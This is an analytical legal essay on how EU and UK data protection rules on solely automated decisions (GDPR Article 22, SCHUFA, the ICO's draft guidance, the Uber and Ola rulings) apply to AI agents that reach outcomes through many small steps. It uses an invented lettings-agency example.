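# Meaningful human involvement when AI agents decide through many small automated steps

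## The "solely automated" test and agents that act in many steps

Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom limits the decisions about people that an organisation may leave entirely to a machine. A bank whose software refuses a loan without human review, or an employer whose system sets pay shift by shift, has to meet conditions that would not apply if a member of staff made the same decision. The EU limits are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten that article as Articles 22A to 22D. Under both versions, whether the limits apply depends largely on whether a person took a real part in the decision, and merely approving whatever the machine proposes does not count.

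The phrase "solely automated" suits a system that processes a file and produces one result, which a person may or may not then review. It fits AI agents poorly. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. It may reach an outcome for a person through dozens of searches, classifications and messages, none of which looks much like a decision about anyone.

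### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives every person whose data an organisation handles "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, such as their health or reliability. The right applies only if the decision produces "legal effects concerning him or her" or "similarly significantly affects him or her".

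Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. A refusal of credit or a loss of income does not change a person's legal status but can harm them as much, and the word "similarly" covers these cases. "Significant effect" can refer to both kinds.

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own protections. In the contract and consent cases, the controller (the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed and is legally responsible for doing so) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express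 a point of view and contest the decision. A solely automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or union membership, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case with suitable safeguards.

Although Article 22 speaks of a "right", the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. The article therefore binds the controller whether or not anyone invokes it.

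The "solely automated" test is much older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and private firms from basing one solely on such a profile. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a version of the second rule to all member states, but only for processing meant to evaluate "personal aspects" such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR dropped that limit, added consent as an exception, included the rule on sensitive data and named human intervention as a safeguard. The word "solely" stayed more or less unchanged throughout, and the GDPR does not define it.

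### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK Parliament defined "solely automated" in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions, Article 22C contains the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers decide by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or as a significant effect.

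The larger change is that UK law now permits most solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided the controller tells people about the decision and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. EU law forbids such decisions, with listed exceptions. A British firm can therefore rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible legal ground that requires it to weigh its own purposes against the individual's rights. A firm in the EU cannot use that ground to avoid the Article 22 prohibition and needs a contract, a law or explicit consent.

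Two restrictions survive, according to draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a controller may not rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of public-interest purposes that Parliament has approved in advance and that need not be weighed against the person's interests. The second restriction is close to the old ban and applies to decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data. The controller needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition. If it relies on the public interest condition, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law.

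The same guidance defines "decision", which neither statute does. The ICO's definition is "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis" which may influence what someone does next or engage a person's rights. It excludes mechanically applying a rule that a human has already set. When a shop has chosen which payment cards it takes, for example, the terminal that rejects the others is not making a decision. In the contrasting example, a lettings platform analyses an applicant's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or blocks the lease. This system evaluates a person, and the ICO calls the result a decision.

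None of this guidance is final. The parent document, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, is a consultation draft dated 31 March 2026, and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU text may also change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law that would reword Article 22. It would replace the "right not to be subject" with a sentence under which a decision with significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also widen the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

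EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, likewise saw a departure from a general ban. This criticism seems overstated for the first change, since "only where" still forbids whatever the exceptions leave out. The addition to the contract exception has a greater effect. At present, a regulator can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could reasonably do the same job. Under the Commission's wording, the availability of an employee would no longer be decisive.

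The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, soon backed away from the new structure. In March, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" wording. But its explanatory recital kept the Commission's point about contracts, that a controller may automate a decision a human could also have taken, though it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective systems.

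That draft was withdrawn from the ambassadors' agenda in late June, which left the file to the incoming Irish presidency (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). The ambassadors examined an Irish text on 7 October without adopting it and agreed a revised one on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The late changes that Rijo describes concerned trade secrets and a report on the burden for small companies, so the June wording is a fair but not conclusive guide to the Council's line on Article 22.

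Nothing has become law. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two institutions can negotiate, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In October, Rudl gave February as the expected date. But on 7 December the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused after a split inside the largest group, the centre-right EPP. The confederation is lobbying for its own amendments, so its account of the politics deserves some caution, but if the talks have stopped, February looks optimistic.

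The reform would affect agents indirectly. Neither the Commission nor the Council's June draft redefines "decision", "solely" or "similarly significantly affects", so any difficulty in applying those terms to agents would remain. But a broader contract exception would give controllers less reason to insist that a human was involved, because they could lawfully automate more decisions.

### How an agent reaches a result

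An agent starts with a goal someone has stated, such as "fill this week's viewings with suitable tenants". It uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model drafts a plan, then writes a structured request to use a tool, such as a database query or an email to send. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the goal as reached or the software hits a preset limit.

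Memory carries information from one step to the next. Part of it is a running record of instructions, tool results and the model's own notes, which the software feeds back to the model at every turn. The agent may also store conclusions in a file or database for use on later days. The final result can be a document, a ranking, a payment or a message that has already been sent.

A step is a single action or intermediate conclusion, and a chain is the sequence of steps that leads to an outcome for a person.

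A credit-scoring model is much easier to supervise than an agent. Its developers fix the inputs in advance, and the model turns them into one number, which one reviewer can check against the file. An agent's steps need not be set in advance, and two applicants may go through different steps in a different order. Some steps, such as sending an email, take effect before anyone sees a result and can't be undone. Later steps can also rely on earlier conclusions. If the agent notes "income irregular" at step 20, it can treat that note as fact at step 30 without going back to the payslips. The reviewer at the end sees the final output and perhaps a summary that the agent itself wrote.

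### Where people come in

The law treats human involvement before a decision differently from human involvement after it. *Meaningful human involvement* is a person's real influence on a decision before it is applied, with the authority, information and competence to change it. A decision with such involvement is not solely automated, so the special rules do not apply. *Human intervention* is review by a person at the affected individual's request, after an automated decision has been made. A controller must provide it because the decision was automated, so it does not count as the involvement that would have taken the decision outside the rules. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system sets credit limits in real time and whose staff look at a file only if the customer objects, and it treats those decisions as lacking meaningful involvement.

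Engineers also say that a human is *in the loop* when the system must stop at an approval point and wait for that person's agreement. A human is *on the loop* when the system carries on by itself while someone watches and can correct or halt it. Being in the loop does not guarantee meaningful involvement, because someone at an approval point can approve everything routinely without influencing the result. This is called rubber-stamping, and it leaves the decision solely automated. A supervisor on the loop may have full power to step in but never open a particular person's file.

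Even a well-meaning reviewer can rubber-stamp decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it missed, when other available information points the other way. Organisations sometimes measure review by its override rate, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change. A rate near zero might mean that reviewers are not really checking, or that the system is usually right.

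### An invented example: the lettings agency

The following case is invented. A lettings agency uses an agent to handle 500 rental applications a day. Each takes about 40 steps, which makes some 20,000 steps daily, most of them as dull as opening an attachment. For one applicant, the steps that turn out to matter are these:

1. The agent reads the payslips that the applicant has uploaded.
2. It finds a document missing and sends an email asking for it within 48 hours.
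3. It searches court records and matches the applicant's name to an entry.
4. It infers from the payslips that the applicant's income is irregular.
5. It lowers the applicant's priority.
6. It offers viewings in order of priority until there are none left.

Each morning an employee approves the day's list, spending about 30 seconds on each file and a little over four hours in total. This puts a human in the loop for the list, but not for the earlier steps involving the email, the deadline, the court record or the inference about income.

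The applicant never receives a refusal. The viewings go to people higher on the list, and the applicant never gets one. There is no identifiable moment of rejection, unlike in the ICO's lettings example, where the platform blocks the lease outright.

The agency is the controller because it chose to rank applicants this way and for this purpose, and buying the agent from a software company would not change that. Its location matters mainly where EU and UK law differ. In Leeds it could try to justify the ranking by its legitimate interests, but in Dublin it would need one of the three exceptions, presumably the contract one. Payslips could cause a problem even in Leeds, because they can show sick pay or union dues, which may reveal sensitive data. If the inference about irregular income drew on a month of sick pay, the ranking would arguably be based partly on health data, and the UK's near-ban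 could apply.

Each condition of the test is hard to apply to this chain. The law refers to "a decision", which could mean the match with the court record, the lowered priority, the approved list, or all 40 steps together. The effect must be significant, and a lower place in one morning's queue is a small effect, though it might become significant if it recurs until no flat is left. It is also unclear whether the employee was meaningfully involved, with only a list, a button and 30 seconds to approve an order of names that was determined many steps earlier. If all the conditions are met, the applicant may contest the decision and ask for a human to review it, but it is hard to see how they would do this when they never received a refusal.

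## Which step counts as the decision

The other conditions depend on which step in the lettings agency's chain counts as "the decision". The step a court picks must have the significant effect, and the court will look for a person's real involvement at that step.

The EU's Court of Justice came closest to an answer in SCHUFA, its 2023 judgment on credit scores, but that case involved only two steps.

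### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics, estimates from the group's past behaviour how likely that person is to repay a debt, and supplies the resulting score to banks and other businesses. A woman known as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not disclose which items it had used or how it had weighted them, saying this was a trade secret. It added that the businesses receiving its scores made the actual decisions about contracts.

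OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who took SCHUFA's side. OQ then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision. Under recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the term "decision" broad enough to cover calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played "a determining role" in the refusal.

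Noguera writes in her *Introductory Note* to the judgment that a bank employee made the final choice to refuse, and that firms had generally understood a person at the last stage to be enough to keep Article 22 from applying. The Court's reasoning does not mention this employee. Because the Court found that the decision was made at the credit agency, nobody acting later at the bank could change whether it was solely automated.

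The Court reasoned mainly that a narrow reading of Article 22 would leave OQ unable to obtain the "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, to which the GDPR entitles people. If SCHUFA's score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, because it would have made no decision. The bank might owe it but generally could not supply it, because it saw the score but not the calculation. The Court called this a gap ("lacuna") in legal protection and also warned that a narrow reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. Two firms could presumably divide a process between them so that the article covered neither part.

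### How much reliance is enough

The Court of Justice took the phrase "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question and set no threshold for it. It was enough that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court did not consider a score that leads to the refusal of half of all applications, or one that matters only to borderline applicants. Nor did it settle whether to look at a lender's general practice or at the individual refusal, or who has to prove the connection between the score and the refusal. Its 2025 credit scoring case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, was instead about the explanation a person is owed.

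German courts soon disagreed. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a legal blog's survey of the cases, shows the lower courts taking a broad view of when the score is decisive. The Leipzig Regional Court required only an abstract risk that it would be. The Bamberg court inferred a decisive role from banks' letters and from the fact that businesses pay for the score, and awarded the claimant €1,000. The Bayreuth court presumed a decisive role and left SCHUFA to disprove it.

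The appeal courts were stricter. They worked from the German text, whose key word, *maßgeblich*, is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order of the Nuremberg appeal court, holds that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) required claimants to point to a decision that rested decisively on the score. The Munich court had already held, in OLG München's *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), that a score no third party ever sees affects no one.

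Germany's Federal Court of Justice resolved much of this question on 21 October 2026. The claimant had received an unexplained table of his SCHUFA scores. For enquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court held that calculating a score is already a decision, even before SCHUFA sends the score to anyone. However, the court held that this decision significantly affects the person only if a third party then relies decisively on the score in making, performing or ending a contract.

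The court also made that reliance much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. German banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves did not rebut the presumption, because the duty is not evidence of how much weight the score carries in practice.

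Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the presumption to lightning and thunder, since a score probably caused a refusal that closely follows it. She welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now demand a full explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the court sent this case and three parallel ones back to Dresden for a new hearing, so the litigation continues.

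Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires an actual decision by the third party. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The lower court found that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, and considered that enough. The higher court annulled the ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not identified a concrete decision about this man.

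The lettings applicant would have some trouble under these rulings because, unlike someone turned down by a bank, they can't identify a refusal and its date. They know only that they weren't offered a viewing. If the agency eventually writes that the flat has gone, a German court might accept that as the adverse decision, but until then there is no decision to which the presumption can apply.

### The ICO's definition and the rule about fixed rules

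The ICO's 2026 draft defines "decision" very broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis. In one of the ICO's examples, a video service's choice of what to recommend to a viewer is a solely automated decision, though usually not a significant one. By that definition, an agent makes many decisions about a rental applicant, such as concluding that a court record is theirs, that their income is irregular or that a document is missing.

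The exclusion for fixed rules, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it takes, removes some of these. But it covers less of an agent's work than the card example suggests. The terminal just reads the type of card. A 48-hour deadline for missing documents may also be a fixed rule, but the agent must first conclude that a document is missing, which can take judgment, for example about whether a screenshot from a banking app counts as a payslip. If the agent concludes that it does not, that finding triggers the human-written rule, and at least the finding looks like a decision under the ICO's definition.

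In earlier guidance on AI, written for the old UK version of Article 22, the ICO advises organisations to identify which step "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the significant effect. This is practical advice for a process like SCHUFA's, but it assumes there is one such step. "Overwhelmingly" also seems to be a stricter test than "draws strongly", so a British firm that followed the guidance might overlook an output that the Court of Justice would treat as a decision.

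No final version appears to have replaced the draft. The ICO (2026) lists 29 May 2026 as the closing date on its consultation page and says a final update will follow. Until then, it is keeping its previous guidance on automated decisions available.

### Three ways to apply the test to a chain

A court could apply the test to each step alone, to the last act only, or to the chain as a whole. To compare the results, suppose that three applicants end the week without a viewing:

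- Ana shares a name with someone in the court records. The agent matches her to the entry and puts her at the bottom of the list.
- Ben has no single serious mark against him. The agent makes twenty small findings, such as a gap between jobs, a short previous tenancy and a slow reply, and each costs him a little priority.
- Cleo uploads no payslip. Under a rule that the agency has set for everyone, the software closes her file after 48 hours.

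We assume for now that the employee's 30-second approval is rubber-stamping and that missing out on a viewing is a significant effect. Both points are debatable, but assuming them lets us focus on which step counts as the decision.

| Applicant | Each step alone | Last act only | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Ben | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
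| Cleo | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

If each step is assessed alone, many steps count as decisions but hardly any have significant effects. Ana is covered because the mistaken match determines everything that follows, much as the score did for OQ, but Ben is not, because no single finding is enough to deny him the viewing. The result also depends on how a developer has divided the work. Splitting one large assessment into five smaller ones would shrink the effect of each step without changing any applicant's outcome.

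The last step in the chain sends invitations from the top of the list down. It applies a fixed rule and evaluates nobody, and it affects Ana and Ben only because the invitations go to other people. A broader version of this approach would treat approval of the list as the last step, so Article 22 would cover a list that was rubber-stamped. But the agency could then avoid Article 22 by giving the list to a conscientious reviewer with real authority to reorder it. If the list showed only names and ranks, the reviewer would still never learn about Ana's namesake.

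Treating the last act as the decision has advantages, because that act usually has a date and an identifiable author. Drawing on a review of cases by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Kalev and Vranjanin write in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?* that courts and regulators mostly focus on the final stage of a process. However, they do not discuss SCHUFA, in which the Court did not limit itself to the final stage.

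Under the whole-chain approach, everything from the application to the allocation of viewings is one decision about whether the applicant gets a viewing. Ben is covered because his twenty findings count together. Cleo probably is not, because a person made the rule that closed her file. That would change if she had uploaded a payslip and the agent had wrongly rejected it.

In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026), Mike defends a version of this approach, arguing partly from the Uber and Ola driver cases that a sequence of automated steps can fall under Article 22 collectively if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or access to services is large enough. This is a scholar's proposal, and the Court of Justice has not endorsed it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has taken a small step in the same direction. According to *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR*, a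 commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the AEPD does not regard every agent workflow as an automated decision, but it wants controllers to assess actions that affect people indirectly or through later processes.

One drawback of the whole-chain approach is that a wider decision is more likely to have involved a person somewhere. If an employee telephones Ben's former landlord halfway through, the agency can argue that its one large decision had human involvement and that Article 22 therefore does not apply. In SCHUFA the Court avoided this problem by isolating the automated score and ignoring the person who came later. The whole-chain approach has to add that human involvement counts only if the person influenced the outcome for this applicant. The ICO's draft would support that, since it describes solely automated processes as ones that "don't reflect real human control over the end result".

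### Whether SCHUFA already covers chains

A simpler argument needs no new theory. In SCHUFA the Court treated an earlier automated output, rather than the final refusal, as the decision, so a court could presumably treat step 3 or step 5 the same way, even though a person later approved the list. This works well for Ana, because the agent's ranking draws strongly on the court match, which makes the match the decision.

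Ben's case is harder because no later step draws strongly on any single finding, yet together the findings explain the whole result. Suppose every applicant starts with 100 points, loses one for each adverse finding, and needs at least 90 to get a viewing. Ben's twenty findings leave him with 80. Disproving one would raise his score only to 81, and he would have to disprove ten to get a viewing.

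A defender of SCHUFA can argue that Ben's 80 points are equivalent to the agency's score. That score also combined many small items, including past payment problems, credit activity and the length of a person's credit history. The Court looked at the resulting number and never asked whether any one item was decisive. The allocation follows Ben's points exactly. On this view, the decision is the lowered priority at step 5, and the twenty findings are its inputs. This seems right, and it means that SCHUFA covers more agents than the twenty-findings problem first suggests. Wherever an agent combines its conclusions into a score, rank or label that later steps follow, a court can treat that output as the decision.

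The argument from SCHUFA needs an output that combines the small steps, so it fails when the agent keeps no score. Suppose the agent answers Ben's email a few hours later than the others, asks him for an extra reference, sends him the booking form when half the slots have gone, and does not chase his former landlord. Each step disadvantages him slightly in a different way, and the system never adds them up. All that is left to examine at the end is a full calendar, so only the whole-chain approach would cover him.

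Many real agents probably fall between these two cases. The language model combines its earlier notes into a ranking, but no fixed weights show how much each note contributed. A court could still treat the ranking as the decision, but it would be much harder to work out whether the note about a short tenancy mattered.

Part of the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA also depends on the involvement of separate firms. The bank could not explain the score because SCHUFA had the information. When a single agency runs the whole chain, it controls all the records, or could keep them, so the information gap largely disappears. The risk of circumvention remains and is perhaps greater, since it is easier to divide a process within one program than between two companies. However, the Court's formal answer refers to a credit agency, a probability value and a third party, so a national court that applied it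 within one firm would be extending it.

One phrase in the judgment gives weak support to the idea that many acts can add up to one decision. The Court said that a "decision" can include "a number of acts" that may affect a person in many ways. In context, this most naturally means that different kinds of act can each be a decision.

### The objection from ordinary administration

If a whole workflow counts as a decision, Article 22 might cover much routine office work. Software sorts post, routes forms and books appointments, and it is involved at some point in most outcomes for customers. Kalev and Vranjanin take a rigid reading of the article to its absurd conclusion, that a webmail service makes an automated decision with legal effects whenever it rejects a wrong password.

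They solve this by separating making a decision from executing one. If a recruiter has decided, and advertised, that candidates need three years' experience, a tool that filters out everyone with less only executes the recruiter's choice. They say the same of software that copies a clerk's actions along a fixed flowchart. But a tool that rates candidates on their tone of voice and body language makes decisions. The distinction resembles the ICO's exclusion for fixed rules.

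The objection matters more in Dublin than in Leeds, because in Dublin the agency would need one of the three exceptions before running such a workflow.

The other two conditions still apply. A rejected password rarely has a significant effect, and many workflows end with a person who really decides. In an example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager then reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. That decision is not solely automated, no matter how many automated steps came before the manager's review.

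Treating the chain as a whole also gives the agency fewer decisions to examine. Its 500 applications a day produce at most 500 decisions, whereas testing each step would mean testing 20,000 steps a day.

By Kalev and Vranjanin's own distinction, most agents make decisions, since an agent that plans its own steps is hard to describe as following a flowchart. They accept that the outcome can be an automated decision when a person sets a broad goal and leaves the software to determine which data to use and how. "Fill this week's viewings with suitable tenants" is such a goal.

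It is less clear that EU law excludes fixed rules. In 2019 the data protection commissioner of Saxony treated the automated filtering and ranking of job applicants as automated decision-making even though the criteria were set beforehand. Kalev and Vranjanin want others to apply this position with caution. Recital 71 gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of an automated decision, and makes no exception for refusals under a rule that a human wrote. Fixed rules can also do harm. Cleo might be self-employed and have no payslips to upload. If closing her file does not count as a decision, Article 22 gives her no right to ask a person to look at it.

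The objection still leaves the problem of where to set the boundaries. A chain that began with the advertisement and ended with the signed lease would include nearly everything the agency does. One workable limit would be to include only the steps that evaluate the applicant and contribute to that applicant's outcome. This would exclude opening an attachment but include the court match. The agency would then need records that show which steps contributed to which outcome, which is a real burden, though a much smaller one than treating all office software as a decision-maker.

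### Chains that cross organisations

The lettings agency's agent might buy the court-record match from a data firm instead of searching the records itself, as a bank buys a credit score. SCHUFA applies most directly to this arrangement. If the agent treats a match as conclusive, the data firm has made a decision about Ana and, in the EU, needs its own exception under Article 22. The agency may have made a second decision by ranking her.

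Which step counts as the decision depends largely on who the controllers are. An agent typically relies on several outside services, such as a model provider and a cloud host. Freshfields reports that the AEPD expects the organisation using the agent to work out the role of each one. A supplier that handles data only on the organisation's behalf is a "processor", while others may be controllers themselves. A company that provides the entire agent as a service will usually be a processor. In that case the agency remains responsible for the steps as if it had carried them out itself, and legally the chain stays within one organisation even if it runs on several companies' servers. A data firm that compiles court records for many customers and chooses its own matching method looks more like SCHUFA.

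Such a firm may be unable to tell whether it is making decisions, because that depends on how its customers' agents use the match. A bank's reliance on a score shows up as a pattern across many loans, but an agent built on a language model may weigh the same match differently each time, so the match could cause one application to be rejected and barely affect the next. Under the German presumption, the data firm would have to prove that its match was not decisive, though the agency would hold most of the evidence.

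PayTechLaw warns that lenders risk triggering Article 22 if they use a score as a knock-out criterion. It advises lenders who want to avoid this to document an assessment in which the score plays only a supporting part. A lettings agency could do the same by recording what its agent did with each match. PayTechLaw also describes a prevailing view among legal scholars that using a supplier's unlawful output is not automatically unlawful, as long as the recipient has its own valid legal basis and acts fairly. The recipient's position is weaker if it knows about the illegality or is jointly responsible for it.

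The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's old scoring provision could authorise SCHUFA's work, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. Paragraph 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, is meant to give credit agencies a legal basis for calculating scores. It is not settled whether the new provision satisfies EU law, and it might not help a firm that sells court-record matches, since these are not scores.

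Ben's problem is harder to solve when several suppliers contribute to the ranking. Suppose the agency buys a court search, an income check, an identity check and a landlord rating from four independent firms, and each moves him down a few places. None of the four outputs plays a determining role, so under SCHUFA none of the firms has made a decision about him, and the agency's ranking is the only decision left. If Ben asks for an explanation, the agency can tell him that his income check came back "amber", but only the supplier knows why. This gap in protection troubled the Court of Justice, but its remedy of treating the supplier's output as the decision is not available to Ben.

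## When small effects add up to a significant one

The comparison of Ana, Ben and Cleo relied on the assumption that missing a viewing is a significant effect. This is far from obvious, because the agent didn't evict anyone or refuse anyone a home. Most of what an agent does falls well short of a legal or similarly significant effect.

### What counts as significant

Legal effects are easier to recognise than "similarly significant" ones. The ICO lists granting or refusing a benefit, visa or permit, calculating the tax someone owes, and imposing a penalty. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds court decisions and pension payments. If the agent handled housing support for a council, a refusal would have a legal effect. But nobody has a legal right to rent a particular private flat, so the lettings applicant has to rely on the words "similarly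 significant".

In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities explained that those words require an effect great or important enough to deserve attention. A decision reaches that level if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against them. The first criterion is nearly circular, but the other two are more useful. Because the three are alternatives, a brief effect can qualify if it is severe enough, and a mild effect might qualify because it lasts.

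The ICO's draft doesn't include duration as a criterion, but it adds "opportunities" to the things a decision may affect. The ICO tells organisations that are unsure to consider the impact on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the ICO's new examples, which include dynamic pricing, could bring more decisions and industries under the rules. The ICO's list helps the applicant by including housing, but it gives no measure of how badly a decision must affect someone's housing, so it doesn't distinguish a £1 rent increase from an eviction.

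The ICO also accepts that the same decision can be trivial for most people but serious for a few, such as children. If an organisation that makes similar decisions at scale cannot confidently tell these groups apart, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

Suppose that 480 of the agency's 500 daily applicants are comfortably housed and 20 must leave their homes by the end of the month. A lower place in the queue is a nuisance to most applicants but could leave any of the 20 homeless. If the application form doesn't ask whether applicants have to move out, the agency in Leeds should offer the UK safeguards to all 500. Few would probably use them, which limits the cost. The same uncertainty is a bigger problem in Dublin, because EU law prohibits the decision for any applicant it seriously affects. An agency that can't identify those applicants needs a valid exception covering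 all 500.

The ICO's advice deals with differences between people. It does not help when no single decision is serious for anyone but thirty decisions together are. The closest decided cases on this problem come from ride-hailing.

### The Ola and Uber rulings of April 2023

Ride-hailing platforms manage their drivers through many small automated steps. Software chooses which driver to offer each ride, sets the fare, updates the driver's rating and estimates how likely the driver is to be cheating.

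On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on requests from six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers, all based in the UK, who wanted to know how these systems worked. They relied on the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court read this right narrowly, so that a platform owes the information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. Each act therefore had to meet all of that article's requirements, including a significant effect. The court granted most of what the drivers asked for and refused one driver's request.

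Assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud probability scores all met the threshold for a significant effect, according to a TechCrunch report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. Deactivating accounts also met it in a separate case the same day, which depended on how much Uber's staff had actually done.

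Pay deductions had met the Article 22 test two years earlier, when the Amsterdam district court found in March 2021 that Ola was docking drivers' pay by entirely automated means. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported the view of the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, that this was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decision-making under Article 22. The court ordered Ola to disclose how it decided on penalties and deductions (WageIndicator, *March 2021*). Reports of the 2023 appeal do not list deductions among the acts that met the test, so the finding about them rests on the 2021 judgment. Deductions are a fairly easy case because each has an amount and a date.

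The two courts disagreed about whether ride allocation, Uber's matching of drivers to passengers, had a legal or significant effect. In 2021 the district court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why it did (EU Law Analysis, 2021). De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that the court thought the influence on drivers too small. The appeal court found that ride allocation did have such an effect.

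TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which draws heavily on statements from the drivers' side, quotes the court as finding that Uber's pricing system, "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent" because it applies to every passenger they carry. The court called the fares "successive decisions, each with financial consequences that determine the income they can earn".

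The court treated each fare as a separate decision but judged significance by the fares' combined effect on a driver's income. The whole-chain approach would instead merge a year of fares into one large decision. A single fare that was a pound too low would surely not have been significant on its own. The same reasoning presumably covers ride allocation, since each offer of work also helps determine what a driver can earn.

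The amount of money at stake is disputed. In a collective action that MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reported in September, a Dutch foundation claims that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, includes provisional estimates by the economic consultancy Oxera. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour, and their income fell by an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, the share was 66.7% and the average fall was £5,337, or about £1.78 a ride for a driver who completes an assumed 3,000 rides a year. The foundation commissioned these estimates and no court has tested them, but they illustrate how a driver could barely notice the loss on any one ride and still lose thousands of pounds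 over a year.

The lawsuit will also test whether the 2023 reasoning holds when a finding of significance has larger consequences. The nine drivers wanted information, so that finding meant only that the platforms had to explain their systems. The foundation wants the court to make Uber stop setting pay the way it does and compensate drivers for losses going back to December 2020. A judge might hesitate to call £1.78 a ride significant if the result is a ban. But Uber could not easily ask for a stricter threshold on that ground, because the appeal court read the right to information as depending on the same test in Article 22.

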